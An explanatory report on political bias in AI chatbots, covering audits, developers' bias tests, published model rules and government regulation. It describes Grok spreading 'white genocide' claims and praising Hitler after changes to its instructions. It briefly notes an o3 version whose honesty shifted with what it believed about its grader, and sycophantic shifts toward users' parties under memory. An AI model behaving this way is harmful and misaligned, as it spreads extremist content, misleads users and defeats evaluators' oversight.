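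The Post also asked each question five times and found that the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more space for context.

Giving both sides isn't always better. When models were asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A high share of left-leaning answers therefore doesn't show how much of the leaning is unwarranted unless readers also look at the questions.

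### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, examined texts that six models wrote before Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 issues, mostly from online guides that match voters with parties, with 77 tasks such as speeches, policy briefs and tweets. They wrote three versions of each prompt, one neutral, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. The models produced 148,302 responses in total.

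Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories, from "only pro" (+2) through neutral (0) to "only con" (−2), with refusals separate. A model's position on an issue is its average score across the neutral prompts. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for instance, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against:

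position = (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83 on the same issue. Grok was also much more supportive than the others of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against −0.03) and of banning burqas and niqabs in public (+1.36, against +0.54). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar positions across the issues, while the OpenAI model stood out mainly for its neutrality.

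In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates. The differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model.

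The party comparison is weaker than it looks, because the distance between a model and a party also depends on how strongly the voter guides say the party agrees or disagrees. Party positions are coded −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that was neutral on everything would be 1 point away from a party with only mild positions and 2 points away from one with only strong positions, whatever their politics. The study's average distances fall between these values, from 1.45 to 1.92, so the ranking may partly reflect which parties have milder positions.

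The neutral prompts also seem to lead models to support the proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues' example prompt requests an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is only one side of the question. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. The five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals have opposing aims.

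Comparisons between models on the same issue are more reliable, because every model got the same prompts. If Grok went along with prompts more than the other models did, that could explain why it supported restrictions on migrants more, but not why it supported a third legal gender less. Its difference from the other models is therefore probably political, at least on gender. The automatic sorting still needs to be checked against human coding, which the researchers have not finished for their sample of 540 texts.

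### Party advice in Denmark

A chatbot's leaning on policy statements doesn't necessarily predict which parties it recommends. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes tests from February and March 2026 in which all the models came out at or left of the centre on a Danish voter guide. The researchers then asked chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters, whose views came from real candidates' answers.

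The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Liberal Party or the Denmark Democrats first. A simple shift to the left wouldn't produce this pattern. One possible explanation is that models learned more about some parties than others, since their training text contains relatively little about Danish politics.

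### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

The Post and Chalmers tests sent prompts through the companies' programming interfaces, which bypass consumer-app features such as memory. Memory lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, measured the effect of memory in 160 Americans' own accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The results are preliminary.

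The participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each election question from their accounts four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

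effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

The result, which covers shifts in either direction, was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. In a separate analysis, memory moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

The average shift was small, but some individual answers changed a lot. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with memory, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, and most of the slant came from what the answers emphasized.

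AI judges are often biased, but comparing answers with memory on and off cancels out most of any consistent bias. A judge that rated every answer slightly too far to the left would make the same mistake in both cases. But the results don't show whether ChatGPT was flattering users or focusing on issues they had shown they cared about. People who agree to install such an extension may also use ChatGPT differently from others.

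### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
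- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 had about 30% less bias than its earlier models and stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions. Emotionally charged questions led to moderate bias, with liberal ones increasing it more than conservative ones. Applying the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias.

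That last figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If, say, 1% of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political ones were biased. The test also leaves out answers that use web search.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and the same request for Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

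Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt, which gives it standing instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the comparison may have favoured Claude over those two. When GPT-5 graded a sample in place of Claude, it agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. But agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share a bias.

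The two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded neutral and helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The choice of grader can therefore affect how much polite evasion raises a model's score.

Anthropic now regularly tests its models for political bias before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate sections on political even-handedness and election integrity.

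Companies that test their own models choose the questions, the definition of bias and usually the grader. OpenAI also uses its evaluation to guide training, so a model could improve on the test more than it does elsewhere. Brookings criticizes OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as too opaque for outsiders to judge. The criticism applies more to OpenAI, since Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions for others to run. Anthropic also ranked two competitors' models above its own, though by margins too small to matter.

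### Why the results disagree

The table compares three tests by company. The first two tests both included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, but the other companies' model versions differ from test to test.

| Company | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test | Swedish issues with mostly neutral texts, out of 107 | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 | 89% |
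| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 | 94–95% |
| xAI | 40% | 9 | 96% |
| Google | 7% | 43 | 97% |

Anthropic's test mostly measures whether a model helps both sides equally when each asks for help. The Post's test measures how a model answers when nobody has asked for a particular side. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, because it may help both sides equally on request but still favor one when no side is requested.

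In the Swedish tests, the models also usually wrote in support of whichever side the prompt took. When a prompt called a proposal a bad idea, 97% to 99% of each model's texts opposed it, and when a prompt called it a good idea, 83% to 93% supported it. The models differed little on this measure, though their responses to the neutral prompts differed a lot.

Answer length may affect whether a model covers both sides. Gemini could do so in 30 words, but a model that normally starts with a conclusion and adds objections later would have to leave the objections out. The 2025 study allowed longer answers, and its readers saw DeepSeek's models as close to neutral. A year later, 70% of a DeepSeek model's short answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The model and the judges had also changed, so length may not explain the difference. Asking the same model the same questions at 30, 150 and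 500 words would isolate the effect of length.

The same answer can be left-wing in one country and ordinary in another. GPT-5.5 endorsed single-payer health care, which divides American parties, but Sweden's main parties all accept tax-funded health care. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar study of American politics, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Some slants don't fit a left-right scale. A study by Meta's Oversight Board, reported in Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026), found that leading chatbots were far more willing to criticize democratic leaders than authoritarian ones.

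**Who judges slant.** The judges were American readers in the 2025 study, one reporter for the Post, and language models in the Swedish, Princeton and company tests. AI judges may have their own leanings. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognized 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. A judge with this tendency would exaggerate a leftward slant, particularly in a study that reports one overall score instead of comparing two conditions.

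The tests define the centre differently. In the Post's test, the ideal answer contains arguments from both sides, even if one side has much better evidence. The Swedish study uses zero to mean neither supporting nor opposing a proposal, and its party comparison uses the parties in parliament. The American readers judged by their own sense of the middle. A model that accurately reported an expert consensus could score as off-centre on all of these measures if one party rejected that consensus.

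In these tests, several leading models leaned left on American policy questions when they took a side, and Grok was more conservative than its competitors on some subjects. The results don't support a single ranking of models from most to least biased.

### Do the answers reflect stable values?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models increasingly have coherent values. It tests whether a utility function can describe models' choices across many scenarios. Such a function assigns each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. This works only if the choices are consistent, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

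A stricter condition applies to gambles. If a gamble gives outcome A with probability p and outcome B otherwise, its utility should be

U(gamble) = p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(B)

*Utility Engineering* reports that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. For example, a model with coherent preferences that values A at 10 and B at 0 should value a 50% chance of each as much as a certain outcome worth 5. The paper interprets the trend as a sign that models develop value systems and don't just repeat opinions. If so, correcting a model's visible behaviour may not be enough to control what it does when it acts more independently.

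Röttger and colleagues found that the models they tested reversed many answers after small changes in wording. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two studies test different kinds of consistency. A model's choices can be consistent within one format and still not predict what it writes in another. For example, a model might choose higher taxes over lower taxes in every forced comparison, then write a balanced essay about taxation.

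Researchers can also find a stable overall leaning in a model whose individual answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gives the left-leaning answer to each of 62 questions with a probability of 70%, independently each time. It will give about 43 left-leaning answers per run, usually within 4 either way, but its answer to any given question will differ between two runs 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

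The 2026 audits support this mixed picture. The Post got similar overall results when it repeated the questions. In the Swedish audit, however, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each had about 55 issues on which no category covered half of their texts across the 77 tasks. This count somewhat exaggerates the inconsistency, because "only pro" and "mostly pro" are separate categories. The OpenAI model was the most consistent, mainly because it often stayed neutral.

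Coherent choices wouldn't prove that a model has values of its own, because a model imitating one consistent character would also make choices that fit a utility function. When Højmark and colleagues changed what a version of o3 believed about its grader, its honesty changed dramatically, so a steady pattern of answers may depend on what the model believes about who is judging it.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that models have a stable default character on some topics and draw from a wider range of opinions on others. They expect further training to make the defaults more stable, and recommend limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting tested. A stronger claim would need evidence from several settings. Researchers could estimate a model's utility function from forced choices, then check whether that function predicts the arguments the model includes in essays and its decisions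 when acting for a user.

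## What are models trained to say on disputed matters, and who decides?

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to state well-supported facts plainly and explain the main positions on disputed values without volunteering their own opinion. Company staff write these rules. Governments can also influence the answers by setting conditions for selling or offering a model, and the businesses and individuals who use it can override many of its defaults.

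### The rules that companies publish

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. They want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Claude should give balanced information on political topics, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as most professionals do with the public. It should usually make the best case for a viewpoint when asked.

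Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This covers open factual questions, such as how much immigration lowers wages, as well as disputes over values. Expert agreement counts as evidence but doesn't settle a question, because Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. Claude has to judge whether a consensus exists, which fits Anthropic's preference for good judgement over strict rules.

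The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sorts questions by type. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights, so the model should say clearly that slavery is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

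OpenAI also wants the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The two can conflict, since a popular belief may have little evidence behind it. The rule about scientific support presumably decides when the claim is factual. Evidence can't set the proportions in disputes over values, so popularity has more influence there.

A model can discuss a disputed topic without taking a stance. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as an agenda in itself, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. It also wants the model to write one-sided arguments on request, even an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The model should avoid "false neutrality" where no real dispute exists, so if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should answer yes.

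The other large American developers have published less. xAI has posted Grok's standing instructions online since May 2025. In an early version, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, so those instructions gave expert consensus less weight than OpenAI's rules do. Google's guidance for the Gemini app is to present a balanced range of views on contested political topics unless the user requests a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of contentious issues. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4.

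Anthropic and OpenAI both let businesses that build on their models change how the models answer disputed questions by default. For example, the operator of a debate-practice app can turn off balanced perspectives in Claude. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

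### How a written rule becomes a training signal

A rule affects a model's parameters only after developers turn it into example answers, instructions for annotators or a standard that another model uses for grading.

OpenAI's early guidelines for human reviewers are an example of the second route. The company published a 2022 version in February 2023. Reviewers were to favour answers that described the viewpoints of different people and movements on controversial topics, and to mark down answers that sided with a political party. The guidelines also suggested breaking a politically loaded question into simpler factual ones where possible.

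Anthropic relies more on models to apply its rules. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution to generate training data and rank possible responses. Anthropic has also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is answering so that no one could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

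In OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), the training has four steps:

1. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant rules, and writes out reasoning that applies them before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developers keep the best.
3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the reasoning and answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them.
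4. Reinforcement learning then rewards new answers that the grading model judges to follow the rules.

OpenAI developed this method for safety rules, such as when to refuse a dangerous request. It could work for political questions too, but the grader would have to detect a slanted choice of facts, which is harder than detecting instructions for making a bomb. Rewarding neutral answers also doesn't by itself keep the answers that still take a side from favoring one side more often than the other.

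Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models may not follow them. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes rules up to three months ahead of its current models. Training may also cover too few situations, or teach the right answer for the wrong reason. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published rules. It used each developer's own models as judges, so a company couldn't blame a failure on an outsider's reading of its rules, and still found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

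Written rules leave many value conflicts unresolved. Anthropic tested twelve models from four companies on scenarios that set one value against another. One scenario was about whether an internet provider should charge low-income communities less, a conflict between social equity and business effectiveness. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. When the rules don't rank two values, the model's choice depends on what it learned in pretraining and the rest of post-training.

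### Who writes and approves the rules

Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the *Model Spec*, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. Staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI has also used public input, including in its September 2025 update, but the company decides which suggestions to accept.

Askell and Carlsmith credit many people and several Claude models with contributing to Claude's constitution. They concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions, and aim for value judgements that a wide range of people could accept. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* objects that they don't say who is in charge of changes or has to approve them. Because the constitution is published, outsiders can at least distinguish a mistake in training from a policy they disagree with.

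### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

A developer can change a model's answers without retraining it. Before each conversation, the developer's software gives the model a block of standing instructions called a system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. The model then predicts each token from the instructions and the conversation together:

P(next token | system prompt, conversation so far)

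Changing the system prompt changes these probabilities without changing any parameters. The new instructions can reach every user within minutes. They can change which sources the model uses and which views from its training it presents, though they can't teach it much.

In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for xAI's Grok included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorization to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

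In early July, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages on X. xAI later blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours, and said the cause was separate from the underlying model. The code had added instructions to be unafraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which together led Grok to echo extremist users.

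The cause of another change that month is harder to identify. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised a fix. The next day, a new version named low fertility rates. Brookings describes a New York Times comparison in which more than half of Grok's answers to a set of political questions moved right between the May and July versions. Brookings thinks fine-tuning was the most likely cause, but xAI had also changed the instructions. The February, May and July 8 incidents are clearer evidence that instructions alone can shift answers, because xAI itself blamed them on changes outside the model.

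OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Outsiders can check such a promise only if they can see the system messages, and even those wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training.

### The US order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles:

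- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

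The best argument for the order is that citizens of every party pay for government software, so it shouldn't favour any one party. The order also responds to a failure in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of people such as the US Founding Fathers, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias.

The principles become harder to apply when a disputed idea includes factual claims. The order's examples of ideology include unconscious bias and systemic racism. Experiments can test whether employers treat identical job applications differently by race, but what a government should do about it is a question of values. An official could judge that a model broke the neutrality rule by reporting the evidence, even though the truth-seeking rule requires it.

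The guidance that followed from the White House budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), was milder than the order's title. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules and create a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. The law firm McCarter & English (2026) notes that agencies must also try to add the principles to existing contracts.

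*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the guidance mainly requires vendors to supply information, and that it exempts national security systems and models under free, open-source licences. The guidance doesn't ban any particular model. ExecutiveGov lists the basic items as an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, resources for users and a way to give feedback. Agencies may also ask about pretraining, post-training and evaluations, but should avoid demanding the model's parameters.

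Agencies have since turned this into contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory rules for its own purchases in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, went further in its first draft of a standard clause. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the draft would have let the government test a system for bias at any time without revealing how, and end the contract if the system failed. Because results depend heavily on the test's format, a vendor couldn't have known in advance whether its model would pass.

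GSA then revised the clause and took comments until August 3, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a version that still requires contractors to ensure that models follow the principles, but exempts models embedded in common commercial products. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, objected that most of its members use or integrate other companies' models and so can't guarantee neutrality. The clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed.

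The order may also influence models sold to everyone, because a company is unlikely to train a separate model for each customer. Fortune (2025) links Anthropic's publicity about even-handedness to the administration's campaign. But this publicity isn't evidence that the models' politics changed, and Brookings found no meaningful shift to the right in mainstream chatbots other than Grok.

### China's rules on political content

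China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services that companies offer to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Besides these political limits, the measures require providers to make answers more accurate. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

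A technical standard from February 2024 translates these duties into tests:

| What the provider tests | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A source of training text | Reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful |
| At least 500 questions the model should refuse | Refuse at least 95% |
| At least 500 questions the model should answer | Refuse no more than 5% |
| A sample of 1,000 generated answers | At least 90% acceptable |

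The third test covers subjects such as China's political system, culture and history, so a provider that blocks all political questions will fail. It has to train the model to answer some of them acceptably and refuse others. The standard also covers training data and annotators, so the state can influence a model's stances well before anyone filters its answers.

These rules help explain why Chinese models refuse questions or give false answers. The American order is narrower, since a company can ignore it if it gives up federal sales, while a company that ignores the Chinese rules can't legally offer its service to the public in China.

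### Four ways to handle disagreement

Most proposals for how models should answer contested questions use one of four approaches. The table applies each approach to the question of whether the United States should raise its minimum wage to $15.

| Approach | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Decline to take sides | Gives the estimates for pay, poverty and jobs, but no recommendation |
| Present the range of reasonable views | Gives the main arguments for and against, and perhaps for a smaller increase |
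| Match public opinion | Says yes in 62% of its answers, if 62% of the public would |
| Adapt to the user | Argues from the values the user has stated |

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call the last three "Overton", "distributional" and "steerable" pluralism.

One reason to train a widely used chatbot not to take sides is that it can talk to hundreds of millions of people, more than any newspaper columnist reaches, so even a slight push could move many of them in the same direction. But declining to take sides can also help one side. If a chatbot won't answer a voter's question about a candidate's criminal conviction, the voter loses relevant information and the candidate benefits. This objection applies more strongly to refusing to discuss a subject than to giving the facts without a recommendation. But even giving only the facts looks wrong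 when the question is whether slavery was acceptable.

Presenting the range of reasonable views gives people arguments they may not have encountered and lets them reach their own conclusions. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and presenting two sides of a settled factual question creates false balance.

Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined coverage of global warming in four major American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles in the sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, although scientists were far less divided.

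Telling readers how many experts hold each view may not fix the problem. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from each side, and they were worse at distinguishing near-unanimous claims from ones that divided the panel than those who saw only the numbers.

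A model can reduce false balance by separating the factual parts of a question from the parts that depend on values. If asked whether schools should require the measles vaccine, it can state without qualification that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, then give the arguments about parental choice and the protection of other children. This works less well when experts are divided, because the model has to decide how much space to give the minority view.

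**Matching public opinion.** If a model's answers must favor someone's views, the public's have a better democratic claim than those of a company's staff or annotators. Matching them would also counter preference tuning's tendency to turn a 60% majority into near-unanimity. But the public can be wrong about facts. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of Americans said God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years, so a model matching that poll would reject human evolution in more than a third of its answers about human origins.

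Each user also sees only one answer. If a model imitated a poll that split 62–38 on the minimum wage, two people asking about it would get opposite answers 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38), and neither would learn that the public was divided. The model could report the poll instead, but developers would still have to choose whose opinion counts, since the majority view in one country may be held by only a small minority in another.

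Models can be trained to adapt their answers to the user. Someone who wants help with a speech for their own party doesn't need the other party's speech too. Adapting also serves people with different values, whom no single default could satisfy. The danger is sycophancy, which could leave people more certain of their mistakes. People tend to prefer models that share their beliefs, so companies have a commercial reason to allow sycophancy.

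OpenAI tries to limit the danger by requiring an explicit instruction before a model departs from truthfulness or objectivity. A user can request a one-sided essay, but the model shouldn't infer from past conversations that a user would like one-sided answers. Memory caused small partisan shifts in ChatGPT's election answers, which suggests this rule is hard to enforce.

### Is full neutrality possible?

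Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that none of these approaches can make a model fully neutral. Training data contain political slants, users bring their own views, and a moderate position is still a political position. For example, a model that always recommends a compromise on the minimum wage takes the side of people who want a compromise.

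"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" proposes eight methods, some for single answers, some for a whole system and one for the market as a whole. For single answers, a model can refuse, avoid taking a position, present several reasonable views or label an answer that isn't neutral. These methods can conflict. A model that refuses a question can't also present several views on it, so a developer has to choose between the methods for each kind of question.

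One proposal for the market as a whole is to have many models with different leanings, much as a country can have a fair press even if no single newspaper is neutral. This would reduce the influence of any one company's rules. But people often choose newspapers whose views they share, and Brookings warns that building chatbots for each political side would divide people further.

Labels avoid that problem, and the American order also allows partisan judgements that users can readily see. Labels work best when a model argues for one side on request, because it can then label the argument accurately. If a slant comes from the training data and neither the model nor its developer has detected it, it will go unlabelled.
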